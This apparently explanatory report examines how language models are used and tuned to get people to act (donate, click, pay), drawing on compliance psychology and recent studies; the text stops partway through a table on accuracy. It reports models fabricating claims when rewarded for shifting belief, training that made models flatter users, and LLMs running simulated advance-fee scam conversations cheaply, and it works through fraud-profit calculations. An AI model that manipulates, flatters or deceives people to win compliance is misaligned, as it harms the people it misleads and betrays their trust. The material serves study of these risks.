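# Compliance-targeted persuasion by language models: what it is, how well it works and how to measure it

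## Persuasion, compliance and manipulation: the terms and the older research

Compliance-targeted persuasion is the use of language to get someone to do a particular thing, such as click a link, sign a petition, install a program or send money. Persuasion in the everyday sense means changing someone's mind. For example, an essay arguing that a malaria charity saves lives at low cost succeeds if readers come away thinking better of the charity, even if they never donate. The sender of a compliance-targeted fundraising message counts it as a success only if the reader donates that day, whether out of conviction, out of guilt or to make the reminders stop. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write this kind of text fluently, and the people who run them can tune them to write it more effectively.

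Social psychologists worked on both kinds of influence for decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary is theirs.

### Attitude, intention and behaviour

An attitude is a person's leaning for or against something, an intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is the act itself. In psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, as *The Role of Psychological Factors in Young Adult Snacking* describes it, a person's attitude towards an act, the approval they expect from others and the difficulty they foresee shape their intention, which is the closest predictor of what they do.

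People's stated intentions do not always match their behaviour. In the early 1930s, at a time of open prejudice against Asians, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, 9 were unsure and 1 said yes. The visits do not seem to explain the refusals, because 113 of 128 establishments that LaPiere had never visited also said no, according to the reply table reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt.

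LaPiere's study has weaknesses. Whoever answered the letter may not have been the clerk who handed over the room key, and the owners may not have pictured a well-dressed couple accompanied by a white professor. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, add that later writers commonly misread the study. LaPiere regarded an attitude as a tendency to act, so he saw the gap as one between people's true attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. On either reading, the written answers were a poor guide to conduct, since people granted in person a request that they refused in writing.

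Experiments give better evidence than correlations of whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. The correlation looks strong, with McDermott (2016) giving an average of .53, which accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately strengthens an intention. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. This means the average treated person ended with a stronger intention than roughly 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%. A later meta-analysis of exercise studies by Rhodes and Dickau found that even less of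 the change in intention carried over to behaviour.

Changing people's intentions does tend to change their behaviour, but by roughly half as much in these units, so anyone who measures only intentions will probably overestimate the effect on behaviour. Researchers still conflate the two. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) object to an online study of nearly 8,000 people whose title said its interventions "motivate action" on climate change, when the study had measured what participants said they intended to do.

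### What psychologists mean by compliance

Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request can be open, as when a collector asks for money at the door, or implied, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning voting. Either way, the recipient recognises that someone is urging a particular response. Under this definition, a person can comply without changing their beliefs.

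Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, is best known for six principles of influence, which he based partly on time spent among salespeople and fundraisers. The principles describe when people generally say yes to requests, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Authority and social proof both draw on the wish to get things right. People defer to expertise and rank, and to some extent they defer to impostors too. Cialdini and Goldstein describe experiments on advertisements with bogus experts, in which the training that best protected participants began by showing them that they had fallen for such an advertisement. Social proof is the habit of using other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own. Its effect is more conditional than popular accounts suggest. In studies of littering, a norm influenced behaviour only when something had drawn attention to it.

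Liking and reciprocity both draw on people's wish to get on with others. People comply more with those they like, even when they have only a slight reason to like them. In experiments by Jerry Burger and colleagues, participants complied more with a stranger who appeared to share their first name, birthday or even type of fingerprint. Nearly all the participants were women, so the result may not apply to men. Reciprocity is the felt duty to repay a favour. Cialdini and Goldstein call it one of the strongest social forces in all human cultures, and studies of restaurant tips show that it also affects commercial dealings between strangers.

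Consistency is the wish to act in line with what one has already said and done. Scarcity, the last of the six, is the tendency to value something more when it is running out.

The best-known finding about consistency is the foot-in-the-door effect, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported in 1966. They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let a team of five or six men into her home for two hours to list her household products. Among the women who received only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap on the telephone three days earlier. In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly road-safety sign on the front lawn. About 17% of people who received only that request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject.

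Freedman and Fraser thought the effect arose because people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as helpful and then act accordingly. The evidence for this is mixed. Cialdini and Goldstein describe one experiment in which participants rated themselves as more helpful after the small favour but were no more likely to comply afterwards, and another, with better measures, in which self-rated helpfulness partly explained who complied. The effect also seems to depend on temperament, since only people who scored high on a scale of preference for consistency showed it.

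The size of the foot-in-the-door effect is uncertain. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, says that the technique often doubles or triples the share of people who agree. But according to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, nobody has reproduced the effect size Freedman and Fraser found in 1966, and the averages in meta-analyses tend to be low. The paper's own direct replication found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. The 1966 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a sequence of requests usually increases compliance.

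Door-in-the-face, a related tactic, has replicated better. The requester first asks for something so large that nearly everyone refuses, then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. Cialdini attributes the tactic's effect to reciprocity, because the smaller request looks like a concession and people feel they should make one in return. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* reports that researchers put Cialdini's original questions to 410 people on a campus in Cologne 45 years later and found almost the same pattern. The average effect is still small, and it is smaller for carrying out the request than for agreeing to it. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* puts the correlation between using the tactic and getting agreement at .14 across 89 comparisons, and the correlation with people carrying out the request at .08 across 53.

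### Two routes to a yes

A shared birthday makes a person more likely to agree to a request, even though it is no reason to agree. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in 1986, offers a general explanation. "Elaboration" means thinking through the arguments in a message. When people have both the motivation and the ability to do this, they take the "central route", and the quality of the arguments determines whether they are persuaded. When either is missing, because the matter seems unimportant or the person is tired or hurried, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's standing or the number of points.

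Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had tested the idea in 1981 on students who heard a proposal for a compulsory final examination. Some were told that it would start the following year and so would affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones mainly among students who expected to be affected. The prestige of the source mattered more among the others. The model also holds that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and predict behaviour better. This matters less to a sender who wants a single payment today rather than a lasting change in attitude.

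Ellen Langer's photocopier experiment is the usual example of responding by shortcut. A stranger asked people at a copier to let her go ahead of them with five pages. According to *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she gave only the empty reason that she had to make copies. When she had twenty pages instead, the empty reason no longer helped. That fits the model, since people think harder when more is at stake, and it suggests that results from trivial requests may not hold for larger ones.

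### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual view in psychology and political science that persuasion is communication intended to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, excluding coercion. Under this definition, a sender's attempt counts as persuasion even if it fails. Compliance is the recipient's behaviour, and it can occur without persuasion, as when someone hands over a wallet at knifepoint.

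*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from a group based largely at Google DeepMind, is the most useful source for the finer distinctions. It treats persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. The paper excludes coercion from persuasion because coercion relies on incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of injury. It also excludes exploitation, the unjust use of someone's circumstances.

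In the charity example, a fundraiser who cites an audited cost per mosquito net is using rational persuasion, while one who invents a deadline is using deception. A fundraiser who plays on a donor's recent grief can manipulate the donor without saying anything untrue. Threatening to publish the names of people who refuse to donate is coercion.

Several of these boundaries are disputed. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some writers use "persuasion" to include force and threats, while others reserve it for rational argument. Susser and colleagues, in an influential definition, treat manipulation as necessarily covert, but the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples. There are everyday ones too, such as a relative who openly sulks until the family gives in.

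Definitions of persuasion that depend on intent are harder to apply when the persuader is a machine. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) deliberately leave intent out of their definition, so an AI system persuades its users whenever it changes what they believe. Their example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though nobody at Google had meant it to convince him of that. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative *outputs* by what the text does and its likely effect on the reader, so a judge can apply the definition without first deciding whether a model intends anything. This approach is more workable for someone who has a text to assess but no access to what produced it.

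The hardest distinction to apply in practice is between reason and manipulation. An appeal to emotion is not always manipulative, because feelings can carry relevant information. A photograph of a sick child may be manipulation, or it may be fair evidence of what a donation is for. Most real messages also mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and also shames the client's body. Anyone who scores text for manipulative cues has to decide how to treat such mixtures.

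Harm doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion either, because honest persuasion can also cause it. El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy even when things turn out well, from outcome harm, which can follow from honest persuasion. For example, someone might use good arguments to convince a parent to cook a nutritious meal, with neither of them knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. European lawmakers combined the two kinds of harm in wording proposed in 2023 for the EU's AI Act, which would have banned manipulative techniques only if they impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision and also caused, or were likely to cause, significant harm.

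### Terms from statistics and from model training

To find out whether a message works, researchers compare its recipients with a control group, who get no message or a neutral one. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the message caused any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce. That difference is the persuasive effect. Researchers often state it in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 10% to 15% is five percentage points, but it is also a 50% increase, which sounds larger.

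A confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. In the first experiment in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, for example, researchers made a request to 174 people, reminding one group of its right to refuse and giving the other actual words for refusing. In the first group 80% complied and in the second 70%, a gap of ten percentage points. The interval around that gap, calculated from the published figures, runs from roughly 3 points in the opposite direction to 23 points in the observed direction. Because it includes zero, the experiment cannot show that the wording changed what people did. The second group did report feeling freer to say no, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. The researchers then ran a larger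 study, which was appropriate given how wide the interval for compliance was.

The training terms describe different ways of changing what a language model writes. The model computes its text using billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set by training on large amounts of text.

Prompting changes a model's instructions but not its weights. Marusich and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, and explain them. They varied only the last instruction, requesting a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. The predictions barely changed (in one dataset they were the same for 56 of 58 cases), while the explanations differed clearly on measures of persuasive language. The extremely persuasive explanations also contained exaggeration and manipulative wording, although the researchers had meant to vary only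 persuasiveness.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as fundraising letters that brought in donations. The model then keeps the tendencies it learned from those examples without needing special instructions.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it needs no examples to copy. The model writes something, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's ratings of the model's answers, usually through a second model trained to predict those ratings. El-Sayed and colleagues point to research in which this made models more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, an unrequested change that raters evidently liked. The reward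 can also be any other result that a computer can record, including whether the person who received the message clicked.

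## What changes when the aim is an action rather than a belief

A sender who wants agreement and a sender who wants an action can start with the same facts and the same readers. But they judge differently which of two drafts worked better, because one measures whether readers agree and the other measures whether they act.

### Two objectives

The usual measure for belief is how far the reader moved. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had language models play the prosecutor in games built from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror. After each round the juror model reported how strongly it favoured conviction, from 0 to 1. The prosecutor's score was, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the last of these numbers minus the starting one:

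belief shift = final belief − initial belief

A reader who goes from 0.1 to 0.4 adds as much to this score as one who goes from 0.5 to 0.8, although the first reader is probably still far from acting.

For an act, the corresponding quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

added compliance = probability of the act with the message − probability of the act without it

Commercial advertisers already train models on something close to this. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that writes product titles for an Alibaba shopping platform. Its objective is the click-through rate of the generated title minus that of a human-written title for the same product. Click-through rate rose by 1.11% in relative terms, so if 5 in every 100 viewers had clicked before, about 5.06 would click afterwards. That gain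 is tiny for any one product but worth having across a large platform. Because the comparison is with existing wording rather than with no advertisement, the result doesn't measure how many clicks advertising adds in total.

The second formula has no term for what the reader thinks. Belief matters to this sender only as one way of getting the act.

### A thousand recipients

Suppose a malaria charity asks 1,000 people to give $10 today (all numbers here are invented). Each person has an agreement score from 0 to 100 and donates if it reaches 70. The charity can send either a long essay on the evidence for mosquito nets or a short appeal with a payment link. The essay raises the scores of doubtful readers but contains nothing new for sympathisers, while the appeal slightly raises the scores of sympathisers only.

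| Recipients | Agreement with no message | After the essay | After the short appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 doubters | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 150 sympathisers | 65 | 65 | 71 |
| 50 regular donors | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 37.75 | 53.75 | 38.65 |
| Number who donate | 50 | 50 | 200 |

The essay raises average agreement by 16 points but brings in no new donors. The appeal raises agreement by only 0.9 points but brings in 150 new donors, so its added compliance is 15 percentage points. Real people don't divide so cleanly into three groups, and a real essay would persuade a few readers to donate. But the ranking can reverse like this whenever the people whose agreement is easiest to raise are not the people who are close to acting.

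The appeal could even work without changing anyone's opinion. If the payment link made donating easy enough that people gave at a score of 65 instead of 70, the same 150 sympathisers would donate with their scores unchanged.

Political scientists have used the same idea to explain who responds to campaigns that urge people to vote. *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?* (Arceneaux and Nickerson, 2009) re-analysed 11 field experiments with a model in which a campaign moves only citizens who are already nearly indifferent between voting and staying at home. Which citizens those are depends on general interest in the election. A campaign aimed at people who never vote may therefore be wasted in a quiet election, when few of them are close to voting.

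The example also shows why a raw count of acts is a poor measure of a message's effect, since 50 of the 200 people who donate after the appeal would have done so anyway. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish two measures that add to the 15-point average. The first is a persuasion rate. Of the 950 people who would not have donated without the appeal, it moved 150, or about 16%. This rate leaves out the regular donors because writing to them is "preaching to the converted". The second is the share of donors who gave because of the appeal, which is 150 of 200, or 75%. Both calculations assume that the appeal put nobody off donating. They also help in deciding whether to improve the targeting or the message, since a small average effect can mean that few people were open to persuasion or that the message failed with those who were.

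The two objectives can diverge even when readers are careful and senders are truthful. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a rational judge and a prosecutor who must report every finding truthfully. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation is complete.

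The prosecutor does better by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She knows the other 40 are innocent. Her belief in guilt is one half in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages 30%, the same as before the investigation. Convictions have risen from 0 to 60 in 100 without any change in her average belief, and she knew throughout why the prosecutor had chosen the investigation.

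### What the objective does to the text

Several features of compliance-targeted text follow from the formula, before anyone looks at a real message.

A message aimed at an action will usually make one specific request. The sender measures success by whether the reader does that one thing, so a reader who learns something, tells a friend and gives to a different charity does not count as a success. A second request or an interesting digression gives the reader something else to do or think about instead.

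Persuasion aimed at an action will also leave little room for delay. Suppose 200 people are ready to donate when they finish reading a message, but it suggests that they wait a day before deciding. If 40% never return to donate, the charity loses 80 donations, even if all 80 people still think well of the charity.

Senders also lose readers who stop to check a message, and they lose more if the message is false. A reader who checks an honest appeal may get distracted and never act on it. A false appeal loses those readers and everyone who discovers that it is false, so senders gain more from preventing checks when their claims are less likely to survive them. Urgency alone is weak evidence of fraud, because honest senders also have deadlines and forgetful readers. Discouraging a reader from checking with someone else is much stronger evidence, because an honest sender has little to gain by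 it.

The recipient doesn't have to agree on reflection. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the judge convicts when the evidence leaves her exactly balanced between convicting and acquitting. If it left her more certain than that, the prosecutor could weaken it a little and win more convictions. A sender who wants only the act gains nothing by convincing the reader more than the act requires, so the shortcuts that psychologists call the peripheral route are good enough.

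The formula also has no term for regret. A donor who regrets giving the next day counts as much as one who is glad they gave. This matters less when the sender's measure includes what people do later. A charity that counts people who are still giving a year later has a reason to avoid appeals that donors come to resent, and so does a shop that subtracts returned goods from its sales. The incentive to ignore regret is strongest for a sender who needs one act and will never deal with the recipient again.

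Ordinary persuasive writing can still work after all of this. The essay on mosquito nets may be just as persuasive to a reader who looks up the trials, argues with a colleague and comes back a week later, and it may be more persuasive if its claims are sound. A writer who wants readers to hold a view next year has to write something that will still convince them then.

Aiming at belief does not make a sender honest, however. When Wei and colleagues rewarded their models only for shifting belief, the number of fabricated claims per game more than quadrupled. They scored the juror's belief after the third exchange, so the prosecutor was not penalized for a lie that would have come out later. When belief is measured seems to matter here as much as the choice between belief and action, because an immediate belief score rewards some of the same shortcuts as a score based on clicks.

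### Reminders and appeals

A lot of text meant to get readers to do something also helps them. For example, a hospital texts patients about their appointments to get them to turn up, not to change their opinion of medicine, and most patients want to turn up.

Reminders work fairly well at getting patients to hospital appointments. Hasvold and Wootton (2011), in *Use of telephone and SMS reminders to improve attendance at hospital appointments*, reviewed 29 studies and found a benefit in all but one. On average, reminders cut the rate of missed appointments by 34%, so a 10% rate would fall to 6.6%, a compliance gain of 3.4 percentage points. Phone calls from a person cut the rate by 39%, compared with 29% for automated reminders.

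The wording of a reminder matters, as well as whether one is sent. *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments* (Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials in the United Kingdom, the first with 10,111 outpatients. Every group got a reminder, and only the wording varied. Patients missed fewer appointments when the reminder stated what a missed appointment costs. This fully qualifies as tuning text for compliance, because the trials compared versions of a message by their effect on behaviour.

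Such a reminder looks much like a fraudulent text message, since both are short, make a single request and give a time. But a patient who rings the hospital to check will find that the appointment exists. A useful test for any compliance-targeted text is whether recipients would still comply if they knew what the sender knows. Patients who knew everything the hospital knows would still want to go, or would cancel for a good reason and free the slot for someone else, so an honest reminder passes. A fraudulent message can't pass, because it depends on the recipient not knowing what the sender knows.

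Fundraising is harder to classify. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared a model with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to charity. Participants were then asked about seven things that might have driven the donations. One was concrete information about what a donation achieves, which any donor would want to have. Two others were anticipated regret about refusing and commitment escalation, the move from small agreements to larger ones that foot-in-the-door also relies on. A donor who knew why the canvasser had raised these might give anyway, or might feel manipulated. The test therefore doesn't give a clear answer for every honest charity, and most of the doubtful cases involve deliberate pressure applied with true facts.

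### What a fraudster maximises

A fraudster also has to consider the cost of working on people who never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this cost to explain why advance-fee letters, which promise the reader a share of a fortune in return for some money up front, so often mention Nigeria. In one online catalogue of these letters, 51% mentioned Nigeria as the source of the fortune and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. By then Nigeria was so closely associated with this fraud that naming it looked like a blunder.

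Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the implausibility is useful. Sending the first letter costs almost nothing, but when someone replies, a person has to keep up a long correspondence. Many of those who reply will realise what is happening or lose their nerve before they pay. Herley calls them false positives. A letter that most people find absurd discourages them from replying and leaves the fraudster with the few who are likely to pay.

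The argument rests on a simple formula for expected profit:

profit = N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

Here N is the number of people who get the letter, and d is the share of them who would pay if the fraudster pursued them. The true positive rate, tp, is the fraction of these potential payers the fraudster pursues, and the false positive rate, fp, is the same fraction for everyone else. G is the net gain from a payer, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. If the fraudster pursued everybody, both rates would be 1, and the fraudster would profit only if d were greater than C / (G + C). If 1% of people would pay, for example, the net gain from each payer would have to be more than 99 times the cost of each failure.

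Suppose a letter goes to a million recipients, of whom 100 would eventually pay a net $2,000 each, and each fruitless correspondence costs $20 in labour. A plausible letter draws replies from 80% of the payers and 1% of everyone else, while an implausible one draws replies from 50% and 0.05%. These figures are invented, but the method of calculation is Herley's.

| | Plausible letter | Implausible letter |
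|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from people who would not | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Profit if a fruitless correspondence costs $20 | a loss of about $40,000 | about $90,000 |
| Profit if it costs 10 cents | about $159,000 | about $99,950 |

At $20, only the letter that persuades fewer people makes money, although the other gets about 18 times as many replies, including more from people who would pay. The response rate to a first message can therefore be a bad guide to how much the message is worth to its sender or how much harm it does.

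The same costs protect people who would fall for a fraud if anyone tried it on them. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the fraudster is fairly good at picking targets. The most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of the potential payers if one person in ten would pay, but only 34% if one in a hundred would, because looking for the rest would mean wasting effort on too many people who would not pay.

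The evidence for Herley's account of the letters is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted how often letters mention Nigeria but had no data on which letters succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of them, copying an easy format that once worked, while a few more careful fraudsters make more money with other stories. In that case, Herley's formula would still be correct, but it would not explain why the letters are written as they are.

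Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, accept Herley's explanation but argue that language models remove the condition it depends on, which is that bringing a respondent to the point of paying takes weeks or months of human effort. They say this effort had always limited these frauds, rather than the number of people who respond to a first email. In their view, students everywhere who were testing whether ChatGPT could write phishing emails that got more clicks were therefore missing the main danger. If a chatbot can do the later work for almost nothing, a fraudster has less reason to drive sceptical people away at the start, and can use subtler stories that appeal to far more people.

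The last row of the table illustrates their point: when a fruitless correspondence costs 10 cents, the plausible letter becomes more profitable. In this example the two letters are equally profitable at a cost of about $6.30, and below that the filter costs the fraudster more than it saves.

Schneier and Raghavan forecast the low cost, and Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, has since measured it for a small fraud in which a seller offers a free item online and collects a delivery fee in advance. Ten current models each played the seller against simulated buyers, for a total of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents a conversation, and the buyer paid in 61% of them. At that cost and with a payment of $35, half the full fee, Herley's condition for pursuing everyone would hold if more than about one in 2,300 of the people the seller talked to paid. If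 each conversation instead took $20 of human labour, more than about 57% would have to pay, because each payment would leave a net gain of only $15.

The payment rate is weak evidence about real people. The buyers were models instructed to want the item, and each model played against itself, so a gullible buyer and a skilful seller look the same in the results. Squire also covered only the conversation, whereas a working fraud needs a listing that stays up and a way to move the money. The realism of the buyers affects the cost figure only through the length of the conversations. Real people might well take longer to decide, but even at a hundred times the price, a conversation would cost $1.50.

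A fraudster who pursues a false positive can lose bank accounts as well as waste labour. Some of the people who reply are decoys, who play along to find out which accounts the money goes to so that banks can shut them down. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which software runs both the scams and the decoys. With the assumed payoffs, the average scam conversation starts to lose money once decoys make up somewhere between 55% and 60% of the people a scammer talks to. That is a very large share, and it was calculated from the model rather than measured in a real market. But because chatbots don't remove the risk from decoys, a fraudster with free labour would still want to screen people, probably during the conversation rather than through an absurd first letter.

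Schneier and Raghavan seem to be right about the direction of the change. When conversation costs less, scammers have less reason to use Herley's filter, though they still need to choose targets. The lower cost also exposes people whom the cost of labour used to protect, including many who would have laughed at the old letters.

### The same words for either purpose

One objection is that compliance-targeted text may not be a distinct kind of text, because the distinction depends on what the sender is trying to maximise, and nobody can tell that from the words alone. For example, a sentence giving the date and place of an appointment might inform a patient, get the patient to attend, or make an impostor seem credible.

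The objection is correct for a single message, because an honest essayist can write an urgent message that ends with one request, and a fraudster can write a calm, well-sourced one. For some audiences, the two objectives also favour the same draft. If all 1,000 people in the charity example had been sympathisers with a score of 65, the message that raised agreement more would have brought in at least as many donors as the other, unless one of them also made donating easier.

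The objection is much weaker once a sender chooses among many messages. In the original example, a charity that tests both drafts keeps the essay if it measures agreement and the short appeal if it counts donations. If a training procedure repeats that choice thousands of times, the messages selected for agreement should come to differ from those selected for donations, even though any one message could have come from either group. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice matters with real readers. In its petition experiments, the effects of different AI conversations on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour, which is hard to explain if the same words serve both aims equally well.

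So the objective depends on how someone selected the text, and the evidence for it is mostly outside the text, in records of which results the sender counted and which drafts the sender dropped. Someone who has only the message can still ask what happens to a recipient who waits, checks or asks a friend. Detection is harder for automatic systems because they usually process only the words, and an honest appointment reminder, like many frauds, is short, sets a deadline and makes a single request.

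## How models are tuned for influence and what happens to the text

A sender can tune a model's text for influence by instructing the model, choosing among its drafts, or training it. The first two methods work even if the company that owns the model doesn't release its weights.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested most of these methods in one series of experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. All of the gains in this study are therefore changes in attitude, not in signatures, payments or clicks.

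### Instructions

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one asked for as much persuasion as possible. Others asked for storytelling, for arguments built on the participant's own moral values, or for deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences before making a case. The most effective instruction, which asked for facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. The second-best instruction moved opinion only 1.4 points more than the basic one, and moral arguments and deep canvassing moved it less than the basic one did.

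When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in claim density (the number of these claims per conversation) accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions.

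That is strong evidence that claim density correlates with persuasion, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves cause the persuasion. A model that has to supply facts may also organise its case better or sound more expert, and the study did not vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

Personal details helped much less than facts. Giving the models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, increased the effect by 0.4 points on average. No way of using the information, in instructions or in training, added more than one point.

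### Picking the best of several drafts

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

For two open models, whose weights anyone can download, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller one, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, rose from about 6 points to about 9, according to the study's 2025 preprint. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far more expensive model. A sender with a modest budget and a good scoring model can therefore get close to the persuasive effect of a leading commercial model of that time. The scoring model is the costly part because it requires tens of thousands of conversations with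 measured results.

The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, which started at 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were similar to one another, so the scoring model had less variety to choose from.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with Alibaba product titles. When a model wrote more titles for each product, the chance that at least one would draw more clicks than the human-written title rose, but the share of individual titles that did so fell, and the titles became more repetitive. Extra drafts therefore help only if they differ and the sender can tell which ones are good.

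### Fine-tuning on persuasive examples

The evidence that fine-tuning on successful examples makes a model more persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the two open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The gain was 0.26 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. One plausible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model learns little about persuasion from copying such a conversation.

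Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a better result. They randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to five groups, each of which read texts on ten political questions. One group read neutral texts and one read texts by GPT-4. The other three read texts by successive versions of a small open model:

- a version trained on conspiracy websites
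- the same version after fine-tuning on persuasive arguments
- that fine-tuned version after preference optimisation, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim and makes the model more likely to write like the one that moved readers more

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). Preference optimisation raised the average only to 0.185, a further d of 0.03.

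The second result doesn't rule out a benefit from preference optimisation. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.18 to 0.24, so the study could have missed a gain more than half as large as the one from fine-tuning. The researchers also drew the preference pairs from the same collection of arguments used for fine-tuning, so the last stage added little new material.

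There are also reasons to be cautious about the first result. A model trained on conspiracy websites may write poor political arguments, and fine-tuning may have partly repaired its text instead of making good text more persuasive. It is also puzzling that GPT-4's texts moved people no more than the neutral ones did, even though it had instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points.

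Dalmiere and colleagues also report a follow-up analysis in which GPT-4 is about 0.13 ahead of the neutral text for a participant with a typical starting opinion. This is hard to reconcile with two group averages of 0.055 and 0.056, and they did not register their analysis plan in advance. For a sender starting from an ordinary chat model, Hackenburg and colleagues' null result is probably the better guide, because their comparison models had normal conversational training and their sample was much larger.

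The largest gain from training in the *Science* study came from OpenAI's own work. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to build a model would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the training produced the gain or whether the company intended it.

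### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings had a correlation of .84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

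| Change | Persuasive effect | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
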